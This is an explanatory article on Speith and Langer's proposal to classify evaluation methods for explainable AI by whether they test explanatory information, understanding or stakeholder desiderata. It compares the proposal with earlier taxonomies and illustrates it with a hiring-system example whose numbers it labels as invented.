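# Timo Speith and Markus Langer on how explainable AI methods should be evaluated

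## What did Speith and Langer find missing in the evaluation of AI explanations?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) research tries to make AI systems understandable to the people who build, use, oversee or are affected by them. Researchers develop explanation methods, which produce information about an AI system or one of its outputs. They also need evaluation methods to test whether an explanation method is good, but they have never agreed on which to use. In *A New Perspective on Evaluation Methods for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Timo Speith and Markus Langer (2023) attributed part of the problem to researchers classifying evaluation methods by how they work, with little regard for the purpose of the explanation.

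Explainable AI exists as a field because many of the most capable AI systems are opaque. A person can follow a small decision tree to see why it rejected a loan application, but can't do the same with a deep neural network, the kind of model behind modern image recognition and language models. Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023), in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, give the usual reason, which is that automated training sets the values of the network's many parameters, and the resulting decision process is hard to translate into human terms. Opacity in this sense is different from secrecy, because even an engineer with access to every number in the network may still be unable to say why it rejected the loan.

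Suppose an image classifier labels a photograph "bird", and Grad-CAM, an explanation method for such classifiers, produces a heatmap marking the regions that counted most towards the label. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) uses a case like this to show that a heatmap marking the bird is not enough to conclude that the classifier works as it should, though most people would conclude this. The classifier may have relied on the bird, or it may have relied on something else, such as the branch, and the explanation method got that wrong. An odd-looking heatmap is just as ambiguous, because either the classifier or the explanation method could be at fault, and the picture alone can't settle which. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) recounts a related finding that some heatmaps look very much like the output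 of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines without using any information about a classifier.

Even when a heatmap accurately shows what drives a model's output, a property researchers call fidelity, whether it is good depends on who wants it and why. The same heatmap can be adequate for a developer looking for a gross fault but inadequate for an auditor looking for discrimination. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who prefers simple models to opaque ones with explanations attached, objected that the heatmap for the most probable label ("wolf") often looks much like the one for an unrelated label ("flute"), so it gives a viewer little help in judging the prediction. Crook and colleagues accept that this may rule heatmaps out for some applications, but reply that the same heatmaps can be enough to expose a classifier that relies on completely irrelevant features. They also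 concede that heatmaps show only the most important features and can miss weaker influences, which someone checking for bias may need to see.

### A vision paper for requirements engineers

When the paper appeared, Speith worked in the philosophy department of the University of Bayreuth and belonged to Saarland University's Center for Perspicuous Computing. Langer worked in psychology at the University of Marburg.

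Speith and Langer wrote for a workshop on explainable systems at the 2023 IEEE requirements engineering conference. Requirements engineering is the part of software development in which engineers work out what users, society and regulators need from a system and make sure the system provides it. Explainability has become one of those requirements, but engineers have trouble saying when a system has met it.

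Speith and Langer's paper is seven pages long, including references. They call it a vision paper, meaning a proposal about where research should go. They ran no experiment, and support the proposal with argument and a first attempt to sort tests that other researchers had published. The paper's listing on the preprint server arXiv shows the wrong abstract, which is about a trade-off between explainability and performance and belongs to the paper by Crook and colleagues. The PDF has the right abstract.

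### The classifications they started from

The most widely used scheme comes from Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. It has three categories.

In application-grounded evaluation, people with the relevant expertise do the real task or a shortened version of it. Researchers test explanations for a diagnostic system by watching doctors diagnose, and they test a system that gives homework hints by checking whether students do better in a later exam. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline: how much a human-written explanation would have helped with the same task.

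Human-grounded evaluation uses simpler tasks, and laypeople can take part. Participants might pick the better of two explanations. In forward simulation, they see an explanation and an input and predict the system's output, whether or not it is correct. In another variant, they say what would have to change for the system to give a different answer.

Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no human participants. It uses a formal measure as a proxy for the quality of the explanation, such as sparsity, which is roughly how few features a model uses. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend it mainly for types of model that earlier experiments with people have already validated. They also allow it for immature methods and where experiments on people would be unethical.

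A year earlier, Bibal and Frénay (2016), in *Interpretability of Machine Learning Models and Representations*, had used two categories. Heuristic-based measures are quantities that researchers can measure directly on a model, such as the number of rules in a list or of nodes in a decision tree. They are convenient, and a training algorithm can optimise them, but many work only within one type of model. A support vector machine, for example, is a classifier with no nodes to count. User-based measures avoid this problem by asking people, for example, which of two models they find more understandable. Bibal and Frénay noted that the literature contained almost no answer to whether the heuristics track what users understand. After a systematic review, Vilone and Longo (2021), in *Notions of explainability and evaluation approaches for explainable artificial intelligence*, similarly divided evaluations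 into human-centred ones and ones with more objective metrics.

Speith and Langer line the three schemes up and attach costs and benefits to each type of test:

| Doshi-Velez and Kim | Bibal and Frénay | Vilone and Longo | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | User-based | Human-centred | Shows real effects on experts who use the system | Slow and expensive |
| Human-grounded | User-based | Human-centred | An affordable way to learn how people process explanations | Says little about specialised settings |
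| Functionally-grounded | Heuristic-based | Objective | Probably the cheapest; avoids small or biased samples of participants | May miss whether the explanation helps anyone |

The categories match a little less closely than the table suggests. In their 2020 preprint *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Vilone and Longo classify a study of sales forecasting as objective evaluation. A company tried two explanation methods over a long period, and forecasts that drew on the explanations beat the initial ones. If sales staff were doing their actual job, this would be an application-grounded test by Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition. Vilone and Longo count it as objective because it was measured by sales figures. "Objective" can evidently describe a study with no human participants or one that didn't ask participants for their opinions.

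### Every box ticked, and the purpose untested

Speith and Langer object that all three schemes rest on properties of the test, such as whether people take part and how expert they are. People ask for explanations for unrelated reasons, such as to find out whether a decision was fair or who is responsible for it. Speith and Langer use "desiderata" for the interests, goals, expectations, needs and demands that stakeholders have regarding an AI system. A researcher could apply tests from each of Doshi-Velez and Kim's categories and learn whether experts and laypeople find an explanation method useful, and whether it has certain mathematical properties. That researcher might still not know whether the method satisfied the relevant desiderata or, as Speith and Langer put it, "why, exactly, it failed".

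Suppose a bank attaches explanations to an opaque lending model so that its staff can catch discriminatory refusals. With the explanations, loan officers get through their files faster and volunteers predict the model's decisions better, and the explanations score high on fidelity. That is one success in each category, but nobody has checked whether the officers caught any discriminatory refusals. If an audit later finds that they missed most of them, the explanations may have left out the decisive factor, or the officers may have seen it without understanding what it meant. The bank can't tell which from its three test results, and the two problems need different remedies.

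The criticism is somewhat hard on Doshi-Velez and Kim. Their paper lists fairness, privacy and trust among the things that interpretability should help people check, and it mentions "less discrimination" as an outcome that an application-grounded test might measure. They also say that such a test directly examines the objective the system was built for. If the bank had made catching discrimination the task, the test would have fit their scheme. But the scheme doesn't require anyone to choose that task, and an evaluation can count as application-grounded either way. Speith and Langer's criticism is stronger on the question of why a method fails. Doshi-Velez and Kim did insist that the three types of evaluation should inform one another, but they listed the links between them as open problems.

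Speith and Langer present their scheme as an addition to the older ones. It classifies tests by the step of the explanation process they examine (the information given, the understanding it produces, or the desiderata it serves). The steps are based on earlier models of that process, including one that both men helped to publish in 2021. A test can then be labelled under both schemes. For example, a questionnaire about whether people find an explanation satisfying is human-centred on the old scheme and a test of information on the new one. Researchers can use the old label to anticipate issues such as cost and biased samples, and the new one to identify which part of the process the result is about.

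### What researchers test in practice

Reviews of the literature support an older and simpler worry than Speith and Langer's, that researchers often do not test their explanations on people. Nauta and colleagues examined 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method at leading computer science conferences. One in three offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a few examples that looked convincing, and one in five included a study with users.

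Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) reported a far lower figure in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They worked with a librarian to search Scopus, a large database of research literature, and found 18,254 papers with XAI terms in the title or abstract. Of these, 253 also had a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in the title or abstract. The team assessed the 253 by hand, set 16 aside as off topic, and found a study with human participants in 128 of the remaining 237. Those 128 papers are 0.7% of the original 18,254, hence the title.

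That figure is a minimum, because the team did not read the other 18,001 papers and so missed any user study that the abstract left out or described in different words. The search also excluded workshop papers, reviews and anything not in English. Suh and colleagues answer that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%. The one in five that Nauta and colleagues found by going through the papers suggests that the error could be larger still, though papers introducing new methods at top conferences are hardly a fair sample of everything that mentions XAI. In both counts, a minority of papers include studies with people.

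Neither count tests Speith and Langer's own point, since a study with participants can ignore the purpose of an explanation just as a formula can. Suh and colleagues' findings about the quality of the 128 studies are more relevant. Many studies asked participants little more than whether they thought the result was explainable, yes or no, or had them compare it with a clearly worse alternative. Thirteen did not report how many people took part. Many recruited students, although earlier research has questioned whether this is valid when the intended users are pilots, doctors or security experts. All of these studies would count as human-centred, but a yes-or-no question about explainability cannot show whether an explanation served its purpose for anyone.

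Dembinsky and colleagues provide the fullest inventory of tests without participants, covering work up to January 2025. They found 362 publications that introduced a measure or a variant of one, and they merged the measures into 41 groups. Eighteen of these groups are aimed directly at fidelity. The measures in the largest group, with 119 publications, compare explanations with an answer presumed to be correct, for instance in annotated or synthetic data. Few of the measures come with a threshold above which an explanation counts as good.

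Dembinsky and colleagues also use the term desiderata, but theirs are seven properties of explanations, such as brevity and consistency. None of the 41 groups measures whether a stakeholder achieved a goal. This is partly because the review excluded evaluation with people, and Dembinsky and colleagues say that automatic scores cannot replace human judgement of whether an explanation helps in practice. Still, a developer could work through the whole inventory without having to consider the explanation's purpose.

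People who use explanation methods seem to evaluate them less thoroughly than this. *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) reports a survey in which 44.1% of respondents compared explanations with expert knowledge, 35.3% used quantitative metrics and 11.8% ran user studies. Comparing an explanation with what an expert expects has the same ambiguity as the bird heatmap. The share of respondents who said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation was also 44.1%. These percentages would fit a sample of only 34 people, in which case a few different answers would change them noticeably.

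*Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) says that the split between tests with and without people is still standard. It also cites a review in which 97% of the papers said that explanations serve users, but most ran no user study. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) makes much the same complaint as Speith and Langer, that the usual measures capture internal characteristics of explanations, with too little attention to whether users achieve their goals. It proposes "purpose-grounded" evaluation in five areas of use, with language models that can also process images in place of human users.

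## What are explanations supposed to achieve, and for whom?

Speith and Langer took the steps of their scheme from *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster et al., 2021), a much longer paper they had published with six colleagues two years earlier. It argues that an explanation method succeeds to the extent that it satisfies stakeholders' desiderata, and that it does so by improving people's understanding of the system. Langer, Daniel Oster and Speith shared first authorship, and they wrote the paper with Holger Hermanns, Lena Kästner, Eva Schmidt, Andreas Sesing and Kevin Baum as part of a project called Explainable Intelligent Systems. The eight covered psychology, philosophy, computer science and law, and they divide the work in XAI among these fields. For example, philosophers are to define fairness and the other desiderata, while psychologists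 find ways to measure whether people understand a system.

### Who wants what

To find out what people expect from explanations, Langer and colleagues ran a term search and collected more than 100 peer-reviewed publications that present XAI as indispensable for satisfying some desideratum. They extracted 29 desiderata and matched them to five classes of stakeholder, which they took over from an earlier survey. Where a publication did not say whose desideratum it was, they mostly used common sense. They discuss two desiderata for each class:

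| Stakeholders | Examples | Desiderata | How an explanation might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Doctors, loan officers, hiring managers | Usability, appropriate trust | Shows when to rely on an output and when to question it |
| Developers | People who design and program the system | Verification, performance | Exposes irrelevant inputs or faulty training data |
| Affected parties | Patients, job applicants, defendants | Fairness, morality | Helps to trace what led to a discriminatory decision |
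| Deployers | A hospital manager who introduces a diagnosis system | Acceptance, legal compliance | Gives staff insight into the system and helps to check that it is safe |
| Regulators | Lawyers, ethicists, politicians | Trustworthiness, accountability | Makes it possible to attribute an error to someone |

One person can belong to several stakeholder classes, and people within a class can differ. For example, a novice developer may want different things from an explanation than an expert developer does.

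Langer and colleagues also recorded whether each publication reported a test of its claim, and most did not. Trust has the longest entry, with 78 publications, of which 67 contained no empirical investigation, two reported evidence that explanations helped, three had mixed results and six were inconclusive. The list therefore mainly records what researchers hope explanations will do. It is also weak evidence of what stakeholders want, since most of the publications assert that without evidence too. The labels are also imprecise. Langer and colleagues mostly kept the wording of their sources, and they warn that different authors may use one word for different desiderata.

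### From explanation method to desideratum

*Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) includes an example that makes the 2021 model easier to follow. A company uses an AI system to rank job applicants using material such as résumés and cognitive ability test results. A hiring manager uses the ranking to decide whom to interview. A rejected applicant might want to know why the system ranked her low. If the company is to hold the manager accountable for relying on the system, she may need to know how it generally uses information about applicants. A developer who wants to improve the system needs to know how the code produces the ranking.

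In the model, these desiderata start the process, and an explanation method then provides explanatory information. A local method, which explains a single output, would suit the applicant. A regulator who wants to know whether the system is fair overall would more likely need a global method, which describes how the system decides in general. The method can also include a person, such as a developer who studies the system and explains it to the regulator.

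The information is supposed to facilitate understanding, but the stakeholder has to engage with it first. Langer and colleagues do not settle what understanding is, which philosophers dispute. They say that it comes in degrees and kinds, and suggest studying it through people's mental models, that is, their inner representations of how a system works. A researcher might ask the manager to draw the system as she imagines it, or to predict how it would rank a given applicant. (Speith and colleagues later proposed treating understanding as a set of such abilities.)

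The manager's understanding then affects whether her desiderata are satisfied, and the result feeds back into the choice of explanation method. If the explanations have not helped, Langer and colleagues recommend that the company work backwards, checking whether the manager understood what she needed to, then whether the information was suitable for conveying it, and then whether the method could produce suitable information at all. Depending on the answer, the company might reword the explanations, switch to another method or develop a new one. The first two checks correspond to the tests of understanding and of information in Speith and Langer's 2023 scheme.

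The model includes context because an explanation that works in one setting can fail in another. People under time pressure, stress or a heavy workload may learn less from the same information. Differences between people also matter. Technical detail can help an expert developer but confuse a novice, and someone looking for bias will read an explanation differently from someone trying to improve accuracy. Langer and colleagues also mention personality, such as how much a person enjoys mental effort.

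The effects of understanding also depend on context. People tend to need more understanding when the stakes are high, and they ask for reasons more often when a decision goes against them. Langer and colleagues cite a study in which explanatory information changed people's judgments of a decision's fairness only when the outcome had violated their expectations. In the hiring case, a company that tested its explanations only on successful applicants might conclude that the explanations made no difference. Since nobody can foresee every influence of context, Langer and colleagues want tests in real settings as well as in the laboratory.

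Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) had already proposed the basic chain in *Metrics for Explainable AI*. In their version, instruction gives users a first mental model of an AI system, good and satisfying explanations improve it, and a better mental model leads to better performance and appropriate trust. They offered this as a hypothesis and used it to identify what researchers should measure at each point. In the journal version, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), they concede that it is "deficient for a variety of reasons" as a psychological model. Langer and colleagues left understanding in the middle of the chain but replaced performance and trust at the end with any desideratum of any stakeholder.

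Speith and Langer credit both models and simplify them into a figure with four boxes: explanation method, explanatory information, understanding, and desiderata satisfaction. An arrow leads back to the start. Hoffman and colleagues had already suggested measuring something at each point. The figure omits context and no longer shows desiderata motivating the process from the outset. It also merges two kinds of satisfaction that the 2021 paper kept apart, which matters most for evaluation.

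### Having a fair system and knowing whether it is fair

Langer and colleagues call a desideratum *substantially* satisfied if the system has the property that the stakeholder wants, such as fairness. It is *epistemically* satisfied if the stakeholder can tell whether, and to what extent, the system has that property. For example, if a stakeholder who wants fairness can tell that a system is unfair, the desideratum is satisfied epistemically but not substantially.

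Suppose the hiring system marks applicants down for gaps in employment, which lowers the ranking of many women who took time out to care for children. The rejected applicant receives a local explanation showing that a two-year gap lowered her ranking the most. She now understands her own result, but she can't tell from one case how the system treats women in general. To learn that, she would need, for example, a comparison of how it ranks men and women with otherwise similar records.

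The hiring manager gets this comparison and spots the pattern. Fairness is now epistemically satisfied for her, but the system's next ranking will be just as unfair as the last. She can make allowances when she decides whom to interview, which may make the company's decisions fairer. The developer can change the system itself. If an explanation shows the developer how much weight the system gives to employment gaps, she knows what to fix, but she still has to alter the model or its training data. Langer and colleagues draw the same conclusion for a study in which users correctly judge a system to be unfair. Better explanations can't solve that problem, though the users' findings may help a developer solve it.

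For other desiderata, the two kinds of satisfaction are closer together. A user who understands a recommendation can better judge how free she is to depart from it, and she also decides more freely. Speith and colleagues add human oversight, which is possible only if certain people understand the system. If the company in the example wants its manager to oversee the ranking, part of what it wants is for her to understand the system.

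An evaluator therefore has to say which kind of satisfaction a test measures. If the company measures bias in the ranking before and after it adds explanations, it will probably find no change, but the explanations may still have served their purpose by letting the manager detect the bias. Asking applicants whether the process felt fair would measure something different, because people can feel fairly treated by a system that discriminates against them.

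### Does everything depend on understanding?

Langer and colleagues claim that understanding is crucial for satisfying desiderata in general. This is plausible for epistemic satisfaction, though there may be exceptions. For example, an applicant who learns from a competent independent auditor that the system is fair arguably knows that it is fair without understanding how it works.

The claim is harder to defend for substantial satisfaction. A developer who notices that the system selects far fewer women than men might make it fairer by retraining it on more balanced data, without finding out how either version ranks people. Langer and colleagues could reply that they count grasping facts about the system's outputs, such as selection rates, as understanding. But under such a broad definition, almost any successful repair would involve understanding, so the claim would be little help in judging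 the value of explanations. Speith and colleagues more modestly hold that understanding mainly brings epistemic satisfaction, that it can support substantial satisfaction and is sometimes required for it, and that the exact relationship is often unclear.

Understanding can even work against a desideratum. Langer and colleagues point out that people who learn when a system tends to fail may trust it less. Their paper is inconsistent about whether this counts as a loss. In this passage, substantial satisfaction consists in the person's actual trust, so the change is a failure. But the paper's list of desiderata describes the aim as appropriate trust, so losing trust in an unreliable system is a success. Asking people only how much they trust a system can't show whether their trust is appropriate.

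### When stakeholders want different things

Satisfying one desideratum can also damage another. An applicant with a low score on a selection test may ask for an explanation, but if it reveals too much, future applicants can game the test and the company can no longer use it to find suitable people. Langer and different co-authors found a related conflict in an earlier study. Giving participants additional information about an automated personnel selection system made it seem more transparent, but they accepted it less. That result might please a regulator but not the company that bought the system.

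The model has no rule for deciding such cases. Langer and colleagues say that some desiderata may be impossible to justify, such as a driver's wish that an autonomous car always put the driver's survival first, and they leave the judgement to ethics, law and the details of each case. That is reasonable, but it means that evaluators have to report whose desiderata an explanation method satisfied and how it affected everyone else's.

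### Making desiderata concrete enough to test

"Fairness" and "accountability" are too vague to test as they stand. Hermanns, who co-wrote the 2021 paper with seven others, has returned to this problem with other colleagues in *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI*, a proposal from May 2026. They object that existing lists of desiderata, including the one from 2021, are largely descriptive and treat fidelity, trust and legal compliance as equal targets, although some desiderata depend on others.

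They propose to classify each desideratum by what it constrains (such as the AI system, the explanation or an institution), by the function it serves and by how people justify it. In the hiring example, identifying what is constrained would keep a developer from trying to remove bias by improving only the explanations, since fairness is a property of the system.

Researchers then map what a desideratum depends on, assess which parts are technically feasible, and turn the gaps into tasks. One of the two worked cases is human oversight, where people must be able to reject ill-intentioned inputs and correct the system's errors. Some of what oversight depends on is already well developed. Fidelity, for example, has tests, some of which alter inputs and check whether the system's output changes as the explanation implies. "Chronology", which concerns the order of events in time, has formal definitions,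 but most current explanation methods lack the causal structure it requires, so the researchers set the task of building methods that preserve temporal and causal order.

A benchmark for that task is at least imaginable. Other tasks on the list, such as working out measurable criteria for whether an explanation is effective, are still research programmes. Hermanns and his colleagues also find that "understandability" lacks a precise definition, which is awkward for a model in which everything depends on understanding. They acknowledge that the dependency maps rest on expert judgement, that other experts could draw them differently, and that nobody has validated the framework on a large scale.

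The stakeholder classes have proved easier to apply. In *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation*, Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2026) used them to analyse a hospital system under the EU AI Act. The system, still in development, predicts, for example, how much longer a patient will need intensive care, to help staff decide whom to move to another ward. Clinicians are the users, patients the affected parties and hospital management the deployer. The developers correspond to what the Act calls the provider.

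Regulators fit less well, because the Act divides their work among several bodies. It also lets the provider of this system certify its own compliance, so the developer partly acts as its own regulator. Affected parties also need to be split. Langer and colleagues treat individuals as representatives of their class, but the Act requires the hospital to inform individual patients when the system plays a part in decisions about them, and separately to assess the risks to patients as a group before it starts using the system.

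Hummel and colleagues learned from the exercise that clinicians need interpretability, usability and a sense of when to rely on the predictions. But to help choose among candidate explanation methods, they used functionally-grounded measures such as complexity and fidelity, which involve no clinicians.

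## What can each kind of test show, and what can it miss?

Fidelity, one of the measures Hummel and colleagues used for the hospital system, counts as a test of explanatory information in Speith and Langer's scheme. They also include tests of understanding and of desiderata, and they split each kind into objective tests, which need no participants, and human-centred tests.

### Tests of explanatory information

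These tests are based on the assumption that information will help someone understand a system if it describes the system accurately, or if the recipient finds it useful and comprehensible. The main objective criterion is fidelity. Speith and Langer distinguish it from completeness, which requires the explanation to include every factor that contributed to the output. Suppose the rejected applicant receives the explanation that a two-year employment gap lowered her ranking. The explanation has high fidelity if the gap did lower her ranking, but it is incomplete if her postcode lowered it too.

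Fidelity is harder to measure than to define. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, describe two common approaches. In perturbation analysis, a program removes or alters parts of an input, starting with the part that the explanation ranks as most important, and records how much the model's prediction deteriorates. If the explanation is right, removing the top-ranked parts should worsen the prediction most. But the result can depend on how the program alters the input, and many such scores combine fidelity with completeness and brevity. In the other approach, researchers plant the decisive features in the data and measure how far the explanation overlaps with them. This assumes that the model learned to use the planted features, which even high accuracy doesn't guarantee. The two approaches can give conflicting results for the same explanation.

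Speith and Langer's example of a human-centred test is the explanation satisfaction scale by Hoffman and colleagues. Participants rate their agreement with statements from 1 ("I disagree strongly") to 5 ("I agree strongly"). Two of the statements are that the explanation of how the tool works is satisfying and that it has sufficient detail.

A bad result on these tests is a useful warning, since people are unlikely to learn much from information that is inaccurate or hard to grasp, but a good result does not show that anyone understands the system better. Low ratings can also mislead. Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, point out that a person may consider an accurate explanation flawed because the model relies on a spurious pattern, or because the person is mistaken about the subject. A hiring manager might give an explanation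 a low score because it reveals that the model penalizes employment gaps, and she objects to the penalty. According to a review cited in *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), satisfaction ratings are more useful when they come from experts, because laypeople's satisfaction may not reflect the quality of an explanation.

### Tests of understanding

The objective example here is model size. The idea is that models with more parameters or rules are harder for people to understand, so a simple model that stands in for an opaque one should be small. Speith and Langer doubt that size is a reliable measure, because there is no agreed limit on how large such a model can be, and people sometimes find a larger model easier to follow than a smaller one.

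The simplest human-centred test is to ask people whether the explanation helped them understand how the system works. Participants may not want to admit that it didn't, or may be unable to tell. Speith and Langer cite psychological research on the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand a device until someone asks them to explain it. A participant who strongly agrees that she understands the hiring system may still answer follow-up questions about it incorrectly.

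Researchers can put those follow-up questions in a quiz, for example by asking which factors most affect the ranking, or they can use a prediction task, such as forward simulation. Speith and Langer list both kinds of test but discuss only the weaknesses of model size and self-reports. Prediction tasks have weaknesses too. A manager may guess the system's ranking from her own sense of who is a strong applicant, without learning anything from the explanation. Baer and colleagues therefore used artificial data that participants had no prior knowledge of. Some participants still predicted the decisions accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used.

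In *Explainability in Focus*, the report of a 2025 computer science seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, Stumpf, Teso and Daly recommend measuring both what people believe they understand and what they actually understand. Comparing the two shows whether users are overconfident, which could lead them to rely on the system too much. The report also calls for a way to assess comprehension before and after people receive explanations, since someone who answers correctly afterwards may already have known the answer.

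Even if a test convincingly shows that a stakeholder's understanding has improved, that understanding may not help them reach their goal. A manager who can predict every ranking might not know that the pattern behind the rankings disadvantages women.

### Tests of desiderata

Tests of desiderata measure the outcome directly. Researchers usually measure trust by asking people about it, and they use tests of work efficiency to measure how well people and machines perform together. Other studies check whether people can find faults in a model. Speith and Langer knew of no objective tests of this kind.

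Such a test shows whether people achieved what they wanted the explanation for. Speith and Langer think it may even be enough on its own if the desideratum is well specified and the test shows that it was satisfied. But if the test shows a failure, it gives little indication why.

A successful result can also mislead, because an explanation may increase trust merely by making an output look justified. Sokol and Vogt mention a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and two colleagues, in which people at a copy machine were more willing to let someone go first if the person gave a reason, even an empty one. If an AI system's explanations work this way, they will do well on a trust questionnaire even though the trust may be unwarranted. Speith and Langer present this as a consequence of ignoring understanding, but part of the problem is the choice of desideratum. The company could instead test for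 warranted trust by checking whether managers follow the system more often when it is right than when it is wrong. An empty explanation should fail that test, whether or not anyone measures understanding.

### Six categories, one of them empty

To see how existing tests are distributed, Speith and Langer sorted the studies and proposals in Vilone and Longo's 2021 review into six categories:

| What the test examines | Objective | Human-centred |
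|---|---|---|
| Explanatory information | Fidelity; completeness; whether the explanation changes when the input or the model's parameters change; text quality | Questionnaires, including the satisfaction scale; comparing explanations |
| Understanding | Model size; whether parts of an image model are interpretable | Questionnaires, including the satisfaction scale; quizzes and prediction tasks; interviews |
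| Desiderata | None identified | Confidence; debugging; human-machine performance; trust; usability; usefulness |

Objective tests mostly assess the explanations themselves, while human-centred tests mostly assess understanding and desiderata. Speith and Langer suggest that the lack of objective tests for desiderata may be a research gap, and that the small number of human-centred tests of information may be another. They caution that their examples are not representative and that only an extensive literature analysis could confirm either gap.

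### An invented evaluation of the hiring system

The numbers in this example are invented. A company wants its hiring managers to notice when the AI system ranks applicants unfairly. It recruits 60 managers and gives 30 of them explanations with the rankings. All 60 then predict which of two applicants the system will rank higher, and flag the unfair rankings in a set. An auditor has already determined which rankings are unfair.

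| Test | Step examined | With explanations | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a factor named in the explanation moves the applicant as the explanation implies | Information | 94% of cases | n/a |
| Average satisfaction with the explanations, from 1 to 5 | Information | 4.4 | n/a |
| Average agreement with "I understand how the system ranks applicants", from 1 to 5 | Understanding | 4.2 | 2.6 |
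| Correct predictions (guessing would give 50%) | Understanding | 53% | 51% |
| Unfair rankings flagged | Desiderata | 30% | 30% |
| Fair rankings flagged by mistake | Desiderata | 12% | 12% |

The explanations are accurate and the managers like them, but the managers can barely predict what the system will do and are no better at spotting unfairness. The explanations give them information but little understanding, and they wrongly believe they understand the system.

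An evaluator who tested only the information would have recommended the explanation method, and so would one who tested only understanding, using the questionnaire. An evaluator who used only the prediction task would have learned that the managers understood little, but not whether the explanations were inaccurate or whether the managers' poor understanding affected how well they detected unfair rankings. An evaluator who tested only the desideratum would probably have advised the company to drop the method, although its information was accurate and might have helped in another form.

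Knowing where the process failed doesn't fully explain why. The managers may have received everything they needed in a form they couldn't use, such as a long list of numbers. Or each explanation may have named only the three most influential factors, when the employment gap usually ranked fourth. The explanations would then have had high fidelity and could have satisfied the managers, who would still have had no chance of noticing the pattern. A clearer display wouldn't help, because the factor that matters would still be missing. The company would need to test for completeness to discover the omission.

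### Testing the parts of an explanation method separately

Sokol and Vogt would look for the fault inside the explanation method. They list Speith and Langer's scheme among existing frameworks, but object that evaluators usually treat an explanation method as a single tool when it consists of several parts. An algorithm extracts information from the model, a chart or text presents it, and a communication process delivers it to the user. The algorithm can also have several parts. LIME, a popular method that explains an output by fitting a simple model around it, has separate components for representing the input, sampling data and generating the explanation.

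Speith and Langer compare their proposal to software testing, in which engineers test each component alone, then with others, then within the whole application, and finally check whether the application meets users' needs. The algorithm mostly needs tests without participants, while the presentation and delivery need tests with people in the intended setting. In the hiring example, the company could first check what the algorithm extracts and then show managers the same information as a list, a chart or a comparison between applicants. If the managers predict better with one of these, the original presentation was a problem.

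Separate tests also guard against explanations that are effective but incorrect. Sokol and Vogt consider these dangerous, while they see a correct explanation that has no effect as only wasted effort. When researchers test everything together, an appealing presentation can hide an error in the algorithm.

Speith and Langer's proposal would make some user studies unnecessary. For example, counterfactual explanations state what would have had to be different for another result. They argue that a new algorithm for producing these explanations needs only tests without participants, because researchers have already tested this type of explanation thoroughly with people. This argument is in tension with their warning that the results of user studies often don't transfer to another setting. Skipping user studies is reasonable for a researcher who is only proposing an algorithm, but a company that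 wants to use the algorithm in hiring would still have to test the explanations with its managers.

### How well do the categories hold up?

Some tests fit more than one category. The satisfaction scale appears in two, because it also includes the statement "From the explanation, I understand how the [software, algorithm, tool] works." Speith and Langer acknowledge this in a footnote. Researchers can manage the problem by reporting the statements about information and those about understanding separately. An average over the whole scale would combine two steps that the scheme is meant to keep apart.

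Model size is a more serious problem. Speith and Langer define tests of understanding as examining whether information helped people understand a system, but counting parameters examines only the model. If a test only had to be aimed at understanding, fidelity could also qualify, since researchers value it partly because they expect accurate information to help people understand. If model size moved to the information category, the interpretability of an image model's parts would have to move too, leaving no objective tests of understanding. Speith and Langer describe their scheme as orthogonal to the older ones, meaning that the step a test examines is independent of whether it uses participants. The two would be much less independent if every objective test were a test of information.

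The empty category for desiderata has a similar explanation. By "objective", Speith and Langer mean only that a test does not rely on human feedback. They add that human-centred tests can also aim to be objective, and that psychologists might call a quiz objective. Stumpf and colleagues do use the word this way. They record separately whether a measurement comes from a human or the model, and whether it is subjective or objective, so a test of what a person actually understands is both human and objective. If Speith and Langer had used these labels, they could have put tests of debugging and work efficiency in the empty category. Under their own definition, no test of trust or usability could go there, because both depend on how people respond.

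Some other desiderata could be tested without participants. For example, a program might use explanations to identify factors that disadvantage women, remove those factors from a hiring system, retrain it and compare how many women it selects before and after. This would test whether the explanations contributed to a fairer system. *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, a 2026 proposal to use language models in place of users when testing explanations against users' goals, might be another example. In 2024, Sokol and Vogt doubted that simulated users could reflect the particular circumstances in which people use an explanation.

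Speith and Langer also give no rule for choosing tests. They say a full assessment has to cover information, understanding and desiderata, but leave it to future research to determine which tests suit a given context. Their scheme therefore doesn't help a company that can afford only one user study decide which one to run. *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* (Speith, 2022) had proposed a decision tree to help people choose explanation methods, but the 2023 paper has no counterpart for tests. Stumpf and colleagues do suggest an order, with checks of fidelity and stability before any user study, so that researchers don't spend participants' time on incorrect explanations. Sokol and Vogt admit that they don't offer a prescriptive workflow either.

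### The wider review

Speith has since carried out a much larger review, covering classifications of XAI evaluation across 160 publications. He presented preliminary results at the Dagstuhl seminar in 2025, and Stumpf and colleagues published the abstract of his talk. He found nearly 250 properties that researchers had proposed for evaluating XAI systems, though many of the terms were synonyms or overlapped. Most classifications still centred on whether a test uses people or mathematics, but newer ones put more emphasis on the explanation process, as the 2023 scheme does.

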